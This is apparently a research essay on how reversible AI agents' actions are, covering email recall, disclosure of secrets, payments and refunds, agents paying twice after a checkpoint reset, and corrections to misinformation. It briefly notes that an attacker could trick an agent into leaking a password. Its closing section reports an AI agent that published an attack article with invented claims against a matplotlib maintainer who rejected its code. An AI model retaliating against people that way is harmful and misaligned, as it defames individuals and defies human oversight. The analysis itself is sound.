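"Undo send" works by delaying the message. Personal Outlook accounts can hold a message for 5 or 10 seconds so that the sender can cancel it. After that, the message is "out of your control", according to Microsoft's *Recall an Outlook email message*. Gmail lets senders choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The default is 5 seconds, according to Levine (2023), *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*.

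While the provider holds the message, the recipient has not received it or learned what it says, so cancelling in time discloses nothing. Railway's delayed deletions work on the same principle. A delay of a few seconds helps a person who notices the mistake while pressing "send", but it is little use to someone who has left an agent to work alone. An agent that sends mail through an API may get no delay at all.

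Message recall tries to delete mail that has already arrived. Microsoft's business email service keeps trying for up to 24 hours to delete the message from each recipient's mailbox. By default, it deletes messages even if they have been read. Outlook's dialog box still states that only unread messages can be recalled, but that text is out of date, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*.

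The older version of recall required the recipient to have Outlook for Windows open. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) put the older version's average success rate at 40% in one place and about 50% in another, and the new version's at over 90%. In a reply below that post, Microsoft gave a figure of 98%, out of millions of recalled messages a day. These rates measure whether copies were deleted, so a recall counts as a success even if two hundred employees read a salary list before it was removed from their mailboxes.

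The same reply stated that fewer than 0.02% of the failures involved recipients outside the organisation. Recall didn't work across organisations at the time, and people who knew this had little reason to try it, so the figure doesn't show that outside recipients are a minor problem.

A recall also doesn't remove copies that a recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, and if a mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled message still turns up in searches for evidence. Messages more than 365 days old can't be recalled unless an administrator changes the limit, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024).

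Recall has recently become possible between organisations, but only with the recipient organisation's consent. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) describes a feature that lets an organisation list outside organisations whose senders may recall messages from its users' mailboxes. The feature is off by default, and Microsoft (2026) listed it as rolling out in August. The company in the example could therefore delete its email to the supplier only if both use Exchange Online and the supplier's administrator had already listed the company. The agent's call to the email tool doesn't show whether these conditions are met.

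Chat apps also delete messages on request, within limits described in Apple's *Unsend or edit a message on Mac*, Signal's *Delete for everyone* and, for WhatsApp, a guide by the consumer group Which?.

| App | Time limit for the sender | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's iMessage | 2 minutes | The original, on devices with older software |
| Signal | 24 hours | Replies that quote the message |
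| WhatsApp | 2 days | Whatever the recipient saw before the deletion |

Signal calls its delete feature a "best effort" to remove a message from every device that received it. WhatsApp launched its version with a seven-minute limit and warned that recipients might see a message before it was deleted, or if the deletion failed (MacRumors, 2017). Some might also read it in a notification. A two-day limit gives the sender more time to notice a mistake, but a message that has been on someone's phone for two days has probably been read.

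Editing sensitive information out of a message can be less effective than deleting the message. iMessage lets a sender edit a message up to five times within 15 minutes, but the recipient can tap "Edited" to see the earlier versions, including any password an agent has edited out.

### Notices that draw attention

Withdrawing a message can itself disclose something. iMessage adds a note to both sides of the conversation when someone unsends a message, and WhatsApp leaves the words "This message was deleted". Price (2017), in *Now WhatsApp Allows You to Delete Messages*, pointed out that recipients will therefore know the sender has something to hide. A writer for the software company CodeTwo reports becoming very curious about what an email says when notified that the sender wants to recall it. If the email is still in the inbox, or a colleague has a forwarded copy, someone who would have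 ignored it may read it because of the notice.

Microsoft's service used to delete recalled messages without telling recipients, which also caused trouble because people who had already read a message were puzzled when it disappeared. Since 2024 administrators have been able to turn on notices, either for all recalled messages or only for those that the recipient had read. The second setting is better for a leaked secret because it doesn't alert people who haven't read the message.

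### How schemes classify a sent message

Designers of labelling schemes disagree about how to classify messages because they count different effects. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, deliberately delivering content to outsiders is R4, their irreversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because an outsider has already received the information. They classify an action by its consequences as well as by the visible object it leaves behind, and people who read a public message may still know what it said after it is deleted.

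Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, classify a mistaken notification as "compensatable" because the agent can follow it with a cancellation message. In their system, TaskVM, a user specifies what an agent should change in various applications and what it must leave alone. For example, to postpone a project briefing by a day, the agent changes a calendar entry and a team announcement. If it announces the wrong day, a second message can still get everyone to the briefing on time. The classification is based on the message's intended effect. Yang, Pu and colleagues write that cancellation notes "counteract the intended effect" but don't guarantee a full rollback.

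TaskVM's description of the world also leaves out what recipients know. The system accepts only information a person could see on the screen, so it can confirm that the correction appears in the chat but not that anyone has read it. In tests of rollback, TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in 4 of 6 applicable trials, while the two ordinary comparison agents restored it in none of theirs. Those tests concerned the state of applications, so they don't show whether a cancellation message reaches people before they act on the mistake.

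Both classifications can be right about the messages they were meant to cover. If a message gives the wrong date for a briefing, a second message can correct it, provided that readers believe it and see it in time. A leaked password does harm because it is accurate, so a message withdrawing it doesn't help and may draw attention to it. *Revisable by Design* has the same difficulty, because it labels sending an email as compensable by a correction, which fits the briefing date but not the password.

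A scheme could in principle classify each message by its content, but a program can check a destination much more easily than it can judge whether a paragraph is confidential. This is the best argument for treating every delivery to outsiders as R4. However, an agent then has to ask before sending even a harmless message, such as one telling a supplier what time lunch is.

Another option is to record the two effects separately. Protective Computing's *Reversibility Boundary Table* (2026), written for an application called PainTracker, has reversible and irreversible classes, plus a class called "Reversible with disclosure boundary" for actions after which the product's own state may still be recoverable. For an email, a similar scheme could record that the sender can delete the copy within a year but can't take back what a reader has learned. This is more useful than a single class to someone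 deciding whether to approve the message.

### Automatic notifications

Agents also send messages without calling a messaging tool. An edit to a shared file may trigger an automatic email to everyone who follows the file. Reverting the edit restores the file but does not recall the emails.

In a real example that didn't involve an agent, Yasskin (2025) reopened an issue on the programming site GitHub on 11 February 2025. An issue is a discussion thread about a piece of work. GitHub automatically emailed the subscribers, including a public mailing list, which received the email four seconds later. Anyone with permission could close the issue again, but the email is still in the archive kept by the web standards body W3C.

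Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by the change itself, ignoring incidental notifications, so the email alone would not make reopening an issue R4. This rule fits awkwardly with their requirement that no outsider has seen the changed state, and they acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every possible notification may give an action a higher class.

A strict reading would make labels nearly useless on shared systems, where most changes notify somebody. A lenient reading is dangerous because some notifications include the text that changed. The archived email contains little more than the words "Reopened #896", which hardly matter. But if an agent pastes the database password into a shared file and the system emails the new paragraph to an outside contractor, the contractor has the password, whether or not the agent intended to send it. An attacker who knew about the notification could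 trick an agent into editing the file to get the password out.

The notification's contents and recipients are therefore a better guide to whether an edit discloses information than the agent's intent. An operator can check them by making a harmless edit and looking at the resulting email. If the notification includes content and goes to outsiders, the operator could turn it off for the agent's edits or treat those edits as disclosures.

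### Replacing a leaked password

A password is valuable only because it opens something, so its owner can make a leaked one worthless. Suppose the supplier has read the setup guide:

| Time | Supplier knows the password | That password works | Supplier can log in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the email | No | Yes | No |
| After the email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After the company replaces the password | Yes | No | No |

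The supplier will always know the old password but can no longer use it. The company has fully restored the earlier state if the effect boundary includes only who can log in, but nothing can restore that state if the boundary includes who knows the old password. Few people would care about that remaining difference.

Changing the password works only if nobody used the old one in the meantime. Suppose the agent sends the email at 10:00 and the company changes the password at 10:40. If someone logged in at 10:20 and copied the customer list, they still have the copy. They may also have created a second account that still works. The company therefore has to check the database's access records too. If those records are missing or incomplete, it can't be sure that changing the password was enough.

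A credential without an expiry date works until somebody cancels it, so a long time can pass before it is replaced. Crane had no reason to cancel the token that the agent later used at PocketOS, because he didn't know it could delete anything.

Recalling the email is a poor substitute for changing the password. Even if the recall removes the email from the mailboxes, the password may still be in a forwarded copy or in somebody's notes. A new password protects the database even if those copies survive, but every program that logs in with the old one will fail until someone updates it. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to credentials in R3, so under their suggested policy an agent that noticed its own leak would have to ask before replacing the password, and the old one would still work while the agent waited. An operator could reasonably approve emergency replacement in advance, at least for credentials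 that few programs use.

### Secrets that can't be replaced

If an agent emails a patient's HIV test result to her employer, the employer will still know it after the email is deleted, and no later action can make the result untrue or irrelevant. That knowledge may itself harm her, for example if a manager starts treating her differently. The law can forbid the employer to dismiss her because of the result, but she might struggle to prove that this was the reason.

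A trade secret, such as a manufacturing process, is also hard to replace. The company could develop a different process, but that would take time, and its competitors would still have the old one. The company's loss depends on who learns the secret. A supplier that has promised confidentiality may keep it for years, but a single public post can end its value.

Many disclosures are harder to remedy than a leaked password but easier to remedy than a leaked diagnosis. A bank can replace a leaked card number within days. If an agent reveals the address of a person hiding from a violent former partner, that person can move house, but with great difficulty. Once a company publishes its quarterly results, an earlier leak of them gives nobody a further advantage, though anyone who traded on the leak has already gained from it. A single "disclosure" class covers all these cases, so an operator also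 needs to know how long the information stays harmful and whether anything can replace it.

### Inadvertent disclosure in law

In US law, a client's confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice are generally privileged, so an opponent can't demand to see them or use them as evidence. Disclosing a communication can waive the privilege. If a company's agent is gathering documents for a lawsuit and sends the other side a memo from the company's lawyer, the company could lose the privilege as well as the memo's secrecy.

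Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b) prevents that waiver if the disclosure was inadvertent and the holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it and then acted promptly and reasonably to correct it. The company can notify the other side under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B). The recipients must then promptly return, destroy or set aside the memo and any copies, and must not use or disclose it until the court settles any dispute about the privilege. If they have already passed it on, they must take reasonable steps to get it back.

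The opposing lawyers may remember every word of the memo, but they can't put it before the court if the privilege stands. The company thus regains control of the copies and much of its protection. The protection isn't complete, because a lawyer who has read the memo may know which questions to ask, and it's hard to prove where a question came from.

Whether the company can keep the memo privileged also depends on where the agent sent it. Rule 502(b) covers disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so it wouldn't apply if the memo had gone to a newspaper. The company may also be protected by an earlier order under Rule 502(d), which allows a federal court to order that disclosures connected with a case before it won't waive the privilege. A company with such an order may not have to show that it took reasonable steps to supervise its agent, which might be hard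 if it let the agent send thousands of documents unchecked.

The owner of a secret often asks a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from using or revealing the secret before the trial. The owner has to show that irreparable harm is likely, which roughly means harm that money awarded later couldn't adequately compensate for. This standard differs from irreversibility, since a $31 loss on unwanted eggs wouldn't meet it even if the purchase couldn't be reversed.

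Courts often find that the loss of a secret is irreparable harm, because a judge can't order people to forget it and the value of lost secrecy is hard to calculate. In *FMC Corp. v. Taiwan Tainan Giant Industrial Co.* (1984), a federal appeals court in New York wrote that a trade secret once lost is "lost forever".

The same court qualified this in *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corp.* (2009). It declined to presume irreparable harm where a rival uses a secret for profit but doesn't spread it, since damages will often fully compensate the owner. If an agent emails a manufacturing process to a competitor that keeps it secret, the owner may therefore be able to recover its losses in money. If the competitor is about to publish the process, the owner has a much stronger case for an injunction, but needs to obtain one before publication.

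## Payments and other transactions

Labelling schemes often put payments in the strictest class. *Revisable by Design* counts settling a financial transaction as irreversible. So do Yang and colleagues, whose system locks a finalised payment on the user's screen and explains why it can't roll the payment back. Yet payments might seem the easiest actions to undo, because any sum of money can be replaced by an equal sum. Courts often award money for a harm that nobody can reverse for the same reason.

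Whether a refund undoes a payment depends, as with the shirt order, on the effect boundary and the principal.

### A card purchase

If the agent buys the $28 shirt with a credit card, the shop first asks the card's issuer (the user's bank) to authorise the charge. The issuer sets aside $28 of the user's credit, but no money moves yet. The shop then claims the money, which is called capturing the payment, and the issuer pays through the card network. Many shops request authorisation and capture at the same time.

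After capture, the shop can give the money back only by sending a refund, which is a new payment in the opposite direction. If the shop refuses, the user can ask the issuer for a chargeback, in which the issuer takes the money back from the shop's bank.

| Stage reached | Who can reverse it | For how long | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The shop, by releasing the hold | Until it captures the payment or the hold lapses | Very little, though the user can't spend that credit meanwhile |
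| Capture | The shop, by a refund, or the issuer, by a chargeback | As long as the shop is willing; generally 120 days for a chargeback under Visa's rules | The shop's processing fee, plus a dispute fee for a chargeback |
| Refund | Nobody alone, since the shop needs the customer to agree to a new charge | As long as the customer is willing | A second processing fee |
| Chargeback | The shop, if its evidence persuades the issuer or the card network | The few weeks the network allows for a reply | Staff time, and further fees if the dispute continues |

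The user can't reverse any of these stages alone, but the law can require the issuer to act. Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, gives a cardholder 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to report it in writing. The issuer must then resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days.

A user who gave an agent their card may struggle to dispute an unwanted purchase as unauthorised, because Regulation Z treats a charge as unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. A user who refuses the parcel may have a better argument, because the regulation's definition of billing errors includes charges for goods the customer didn't accept.

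### An instant bank transfer

Suppose the agent pays a $500 invoice through FedNow, the US Federal Reserve's instant payment service, and enters the wrong account number. The Federal Reserve's rules make the transfer final once it settles, which takes seconds, and the receiving bank must make the money available almost immediately. The sender has no hold to release or chargeback to request. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank doesn't have to return it, and the recipient may already have spent it.

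A regulator can protect the sender without reversing the transfer. In October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse most people who are tricked by fraudsters into sending an instant payment, up to £85,000 and normally within five business days. The transfer stays final and the fraudster may keep the money, but the sending and receiving banks share the cost of repaying the victim. The rule doesn't cover a customer who enters the wrong account number, so if an agent made that mistake, its user would depend on the recipient to return the money.

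### What a refund leaves behind

Even a full and prompt refund can leave the user worse off. Suppose someone has $40 in the bank when their agent buys the shirt with a debit card. A $30 phone bill arrives before the refund does, and the bank charges a $35 overdraft fee.

| Event | Balance with no purchase | Balance with the purchase and a full refund |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $40 | $40 |
| Shirt | No change | $12 |
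| Phone bill | $10 | −$18 |
| Overdraft fee | No change | −$53 |
| Refund | No change | −$25 |

The shop has refunded the full price of the shirt, but the customer still has $35 less than if the agent had bought nothing, a loss larger than the shirt's price.

Other losses don't show up in the balance. If the customer had wanted a $28 train ticket, and its price rose to $45 while the refund was on its way, the refund is $17 short. The shop also loses $1.11 if its payment company charges 2.9% plus 30 cents and keeps the fee on refunded sales.

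### Correct compensation

Database researchers have studied the same problem since Gray's example of the travel agent who has to cancel finished bookings. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with long transactions that tie up a database and keep shorter ones waiting. It proposes splitting such a transaction into a series of smaller transactions, called a saga. The database guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions "amend a partial execution".

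Each step has its own compensation, and the system runs the compensations in reverse order. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then fails to get a car, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. *A trace semantics for long-running transactions* (Butler, Hoare and Ferreira, 2005) explains that programmers have to write these compensations because a system can't save a copy of the real world and restore it later. A compensation only has to reach "an acceptable approximation" of the earlier state. In the paper's example, a bookshop that has charged for an out-of-print book credits the customer's account and sends a letter of apology.

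Someone still has to decide what is acceptable. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, offer a precise test. Let *T* be the transaction to compensate for, *C* its compensation, and *D* the transactions that read data *T* had changed. Let *X* be a history containing all three, and *Y* a history containing only *D*. Starting from a state *S*, the compensation is sound if, for some such *Y*,

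*X*(*S*) = *Y*(*S*)

Under this test, everyone else's work must end up as it could have if *T* had never happened. The overdraft fails because the balance is −$25 in one history and $10 in the other.

Korth and colleagues allow a range of compensations, with ordinary undo at one end. If no other transaction has read what the original transaction *T* changed, the compensating transaction *C* must simply undo *T*. Otherwise, *C* may have to do something quite different, and the designer has to decide what. For example, when a customer returns goods, the original sale may already have triggered an order to a supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the compensation reverses those as well as the charge.

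Whether cancelling an airline booking undoes all its effects depends on the situation. Suppose a flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are taken, and the airline has turned away 10 requests. One customer reserves the last five seats. Another asks for three, and the airline refuses. The first customer then cancels. The flight is back to 95 reservations, but the second customer still has no seats and the count of refusals is now 11. Without the first customer, there would have been 98 reservations and 10 refusals. Korth and colleagues call the actual outcome unsound but "intuitively acceptable".

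If only 90 seats had been taken at the start, there would have been room for both customers. After the cancellation, the flight would have 93 reservations and 10 refusals, as if the first customer had never called. The cancellation subtracts five in both cases, but it is sound only in this one. Korth and colleagues prove that compensation is sound if each of its operations can be swapped with every operation of the other transactions without changing the result, as with edits to separate paragraphs of a file. Adding and subtracting seats can be swapped, but refusing a customer because the flight is full, or charging a fee because a balance is below zero, depends on what came before, so the order can matter.

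For cases like the full flight, the theory defines weaker standards. Under these, the final state can differ from what it would have been without *T*, as long as it still meets conditions that somebody has to choose, such as having no more reservations than seats. The theory does not cover Gray's real actions, such as dispensing cash.

### Resetting an agent after it has paid

Many programs for running agents save checkpoints, so that an operator can return an agent to an earlier point and let it try again. A reset erases the agent's memory of any payment made since then but does not reverse the payment, so the agent may pay twice.

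*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends someone $500 and then crashes. The program restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, the agent pays again, and the recipient has now received $1,000.

Payment services typically prevent duplicate payments by having the caller attach a unique reference to each one. If the same reference arrives twice, the service pays only once. This works for an ordinary program that retries with an identical request. A language model writes its request from scratch after a reset and may attach a new reference, so the service treats it as a new payment. Both transfers look legitimate in the service's records.

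To test this, Zheng and colleagues ran the programming agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a reset and in none of the 10 without one. Ten trials with one model can't show how often real agents pay twice. But the researchers also surveyed 12 widely used programs for building and running agents and found reports of related faults in all of them, including repeated charges and emails. None guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

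A reset can also restore a one-time approval that the agent has already used. In the same tests, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected the restored ones, while a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted them again.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. If a restored agent requests a payment that matches one in the log, it gets the earlier response and no money moves. If the recipient or amount differs, the payment waits until somebody explicitly confirms a new course of action. They haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the model comparing the requests could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a similar method in a recovery system called Crab, which gives restored agents stored responses so they don't repeat completed actions.

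None of this gets the second $500 back from Bob. The law of mistaken payments determines whether he has to return it.

### Citibank pays off Revlon's loan

Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them the whole outstanding principal, $894 million of its own money, three years before Revlon had to repay it (*In re: Citibank*, Second Circuit Court of Appeals, 2022).

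The easiest way to enter the transaction was to treat the loan as fully repaid and direct the principal to an account inside the bank. Staff had to set three fields to do this, but they set only one. Three people approved the payment. The software warned one of them that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount, and he was expecting the interest to be sent out.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next morning and asked for the money back that afternoon. Managers for about 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused. They had an incentive to keep the money because Revlon was deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

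In a separate opinion in the case, Judge Park (2022) wrote that the law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake. The lenders relied on an exception called "discharge for value", which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor made no misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court applied this exception to a bank transfer of nearly $2 million in 1991.

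The trial judge ruled for the lenders in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), holding that the transfers were final and "not subject to revocation". Citibank had apparently never made a mistake like this, and he thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for the lenders to suspect one.

The Second Circuit set that judgment aside in September 2022 and sent the case back. It held that the lenders' managers had seen enough warning signs that a prudent person would have asked about the payment. For example, the loan agreement entitled the lenders to notice of an early repayment, and they had received none. The court also held that the exception covers only money the creditor is entitled to at the time, and Revlon's debt wasn't yet due.

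Citibank made these transfers on the same day, and they were all of the same kind. Some of the money came back on request, and the rest stayed with the lenders' side for more than two years. Citibank's legal claim to it depended on when the debt was due and what the recipients had reason to suspect, neither of which is a general property of bank transfers. The claim would also have been worth less if the recipients had spent the money. Within days of the lawsuits, the trial court temporarily barred them from moving it, and they agreed to extend the order until the trial.

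A realist can treat what the managers knew on 11 August as a fact about the situation, but the two courts largely agreed on the facts and still reached opposite conclusions. Citibank could find out whether it had a right to the money only by asking people with the authority to decide, whereas an administrator who doubts that a backup exists can look for it.

### The DAO theft

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that records who owns a digital currency called ether. Many independent computers keep copies of it, and no bank can cancel a transfer. Fortune (2016) described any executed transaction on a blockchain as inherently irreversible, even if it results from an exploit.

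The DAO was an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. On 17 June 2016, *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, by Ethereum's co-founder (Buterin, 2016), announced that an attacker was draining the fund by exploiting a flaw that let them collect the same money many times. The ether had gone into a second fund, or "child DAO", and the attacker couldn't withdraw it immediately, which gave other people time to act. One group of programmers tried to take the money back with similar methods and partly succeeded.

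The proposal that succeeded was a "hard fork", a change to the ledger's rules that takes effect only on computers whose operators adopt it. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single entity, including the Ethereum Foundation, could make the decision, and turned to the community. On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, an "irregular state change" moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, a program that paid back the fund's investors. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners, the operators whose computers add new blocks, followed the new rules.

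The fork was closer to compensation than to the full rollback Fortune called it. A rollback to 16 June would have erased a month of everyone else's transactions on Ethereum. The fork left the old entries in place and added a new one that moved the ether. Hacking Distributed's *How the Ethereum Hard Fork Can Fail* (2016) pointed out that the refund contract took over the old fund's balance but left the fund itself intact.

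Some people rejected the change and kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. Its declaration of independence defends the original ledger's "immutability". The attacker's holdings there were still largely intact in September 2016, when Fortune put Ethereum Classic's total market value at $119 million. The fork therefore reversed the theft on only one of two ledgers that had the same history until then. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Ethereum Foundation supported the new chain without opposing the old one.

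Objectors also disputed who had the right to decide. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, the developer Peter Todd argued that the fork was a very bad idea, but that if it went ahead, the community should have real control over the decision. Fortune reported the complaint that some influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to gain.

The fork shows that "final" transfers can be reversed if enough people agree to change the rules. But a user whose agent sends one ether to the wrong address can't expect thousands of strangers to adopt new software to get it back.

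### Who makes a payment final

Someone who defends labelling actions as reversible or irreversible can reasonably argue that finality depends on the type of payment, because a central bank or payment network sets one rule for every transfer of a certain kind. The rule lets people know when money is theirs to spend. A shop that ships goods on receiving an instant payment depends on such a rule. New York's highest court had the same purpose in 1991, when it said that an innocent recipient of money it was owed "should not have to wonder whether it may retain the funds".

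The critic replies that these rules have exceptions and that someone has to decide when the exceptions apply. A label could include an exception, such as "final unless the recipient had notice of a mistake", but the courts in the Citibank case disagreed about exactly that condition. Like a label that depends on an untested backup, such a label can be correct but of little use to an agent about to send money.

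If reversibility depends on how an action is described, a payment can be both final and refundable. When a recipient returns a mistaken $500 transfer, the payment system records two final transfers, but the sender's balance is back where it was. A scheme that classifies settlement as irreversible describes the ledger entry correctly, but a user can't learn from it whether the money might come back.

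An operator deciding how an agent may pay needs to know who could return the money and whether they would have to. If the agent pays a shop $500 by card and the goods never arrive, the user can dispute the charge even if the shop refuses to help. If the agent pays by instant transfer, the user may only be able to ask the recipient for the money back, and the recipient can refuse.

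## Changes in what people believe and plan

If an agent emails eight people that Thursday's meeting is off, it changes what they believe and perhaps where they will be on Thursday. Deleting the email afterwards undoes neither change, and the recipients can't give back a belief the way they could return a mistaken payment.

Whether anyone can undo the announcement depends on whether effects on people's minds belong inside the effect boundary. If they do, almost any action that somebody notices is irreversible, because it leaves a memory. If they don't, an agent that publishes a false accusation undoes it by deleting the page. The choice would matter less if corrections reliably removed false beliefs, and psychologists have tested how well they work.

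### What a correction leaves behind

People often keep using information after learning that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes how it affects memory, reasoning and decisions. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* outlines a common experimental design in which people read a story containing a false claim, read a second text that retracts it, and then answer questions about the events.

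Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people reports of a warehouse fire. An early report said a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, but a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint when they explained the smoke. They did this less often when the reports offered another cause, such as arson.

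*Enhancing misinformation correction* reports the opinions of 876 people on an issue at the start, after they read misinformation about it, and after they read a retraction. The average rose from 4.08 to 4.82, then fell to 4.62. The retraction reversed 0.20 of the 0.74 shift, or a little over a quarter.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies and found that evidence still affected verdicts after judges told jurors to disregard it. The effect can depend on the judge's reason for excluding the evidence. In *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997), mock jurors were given a murder case with an incriminating recording. They largely ignored the recording if they learned that the judge had excluded it as unreliable, but were more likely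 to convict if they learned that it was excluded because the police had made it illegally. An illegal recording may still be accurate, so these jurors weren't necessarily relying on a false belief, and their behaviour is better evidence about how people respond to leaked secrets than about how they respond to mistaken announcements.

Corrections often work. In a meta-analysis that combined the results of 65 studies with 23,604 participants in total, corrections had a moderate effect on misinformation about science, health, politics, marketing and crime (reported in PsyPost, 2018).

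A later meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science was much less favourable. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) reports its average effect as *d* = 0.11, across 245 results from 75 studies, but disputes the meta-analysis's conclusion that corrections had on average failed. *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. At 0.11, the average person who saw a correction would hold a more accurate belief than about 54% of those who saw none. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.26, which is compatible with either no benefit or a small one.

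Chan and Albarracin (2025) explain in their *Reply to* Butler and colleagues that they combined several kinds of study, including work on debunking and on continued influence. That makes the average hard to apply to reversibility. Comparing people who saw a correction with people who saw only the false claim measures how much of the claim's effect the correction removes, while comparing them with people who never saw the claim measures how much remains. A correction can remove much of the effect and still leave a lot of it, but exact restoration requires that none remain. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, distrusts such averages more generally, because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies.

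Randomized experiments can show that a correction caused a change, but they show much less about lasting effects outside the laboratory. In these experiments, the story is often invented, a wrong answer has no consequences, everyone sees the correction, and the test may follow within minutes. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) made that delay part of the experiment and found that simple reminders made the effects of corrections last longer. An agent's readers may get no reminder, and some will never see the correction.

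Even a successful correction may not change what people do. The doctoral thesis *As a matter of fact, facts don't always matter* (2026) concludes that corrections can debunk a false claim but have a limited effect on attitudes and intentions.

### Calling off a meeting by mistake

Suppose an agent confuses two meetings and, on Monday morning, emails eight people that Thursday's meeting in Chicago has been canceled. A correction follows. To separate plans from beliefs, assume that everyone reads the correction as soon as it arrives and believes it completely.

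| When the agent corrects itself | What people have done by then | What it takes to hold the meeting as planned |
|---|---|---|
| After ten minutes | Five have read the first email, and nobody has changed anything | Reading a second email |
| After a day | Two have accepted other meetings at the same hour, and the office manager has given the room to another team | Three requests, any of which somebody may refuse |
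| After one person has rebooked her travel | She has also swapped her Chicago flight for one to Denver, where a client expects her | All of the above, a seat on a flight to Chicago, perhaps $240 in extra fares, and a client willing to wait |

By assumption, the correction restores the same true belief in all three cases. The plans are harder to restore in each successive case because more people have to agree. The traveller may know that the meeting is on and still be unable to attend.

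The delay matters only because it gives people time to commit to plans. If the agent had sent the email on Friday night and nobody had opened it before Monday, a correction on Sunday would have caused almost no trouble. But someone standing at an airline counter when the email arrived might have rebooked within ten minutes.

With deleted data, the aim was often to remove the agent's change and keep other people's later work. Here the agent's mistake caused the later work. Let *s* be the state before the email and *w*₀ be what everyone would have done without it. A full remedy would have to reach *w*₀(*s*), in which the traveller is on her way to Chicago and the client in Denver was never expecting her. The correction gives people a reason to move towards that state, but they have to make the changes themselves.

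A change of belief alone can also have a lasting effect. The eight people may trust the agent's next announcement less and phone the organiser to check it. The call takes a few minutes and may even be a sensible response.

### Promises that people have acted on

Contract law similarly distinguishes believing a promise from acting on it. Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, covers reliance on promises. A promise can be binding, even without a bargain, if the person making it should reasonably have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. Courts may limit the remedy as justice requires.

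In *Ricketts v. Scothorn*, an 1898 Nebraska case, a man gave his granddaughter a note promising her $2,000 so that she wouldn't have to work, and she quit her job as a bookkeeper. After he died, his executor refused to pay. The court made the estate pay because she had acted on the promise. If she had believed him but kept her job, she would probably have had no claim, since she had given nothing in return.

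The Privy Council in London decided a case even closer to the meeting example, *Ajayi v. R. T. Briscoe (Nigeria) Ltd* (1964). It held that someone who promises not to insist on a legal right can generally go back on the promise by giving reasonable notice, so that the other party has a chance to resume their earlier position. The promise becomes final only if the other party can't resume that position.

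The traveller couldn't rely directly on either rule, because an email calling off a meeting is a statement of fact, not a promise. She might have to show that the organiser was careless in giving people information to act on, and courts limit such claims. But the cases show that judges can take account of changed plans without treating every changed belief as a legal injury. When they award reliance damages, they try to put a person where she would have been if nobody had made the promise, which is *w*₀(*s*) as far as money can restore it.

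### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires the involvement of a person who understands any new code. The maintainers had also set the task aside for beginners.

The agent responded by publishing an attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent accused him of prejudice, speculated that he was insecure and afraid of competition, and presented invented details as facts.

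The steps were technically easy to reverse. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own account, lists putting the article on a website and linking to it from the matplotlib discussion. The first link had the wrong address, so the agent deleted that comment and posted another. But the same list includes "Made it a permanent public record".

Shambaugh's first account reports that the agent apologised in the discussion and in a separate post. He later wrote that the attack article stayed online after the apology. SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, a repost of a news report, describes the article as "now-removed", but adds that a saved version on GitHub and the comment linking to the article were still there. People could still find the text, whichever account is right.

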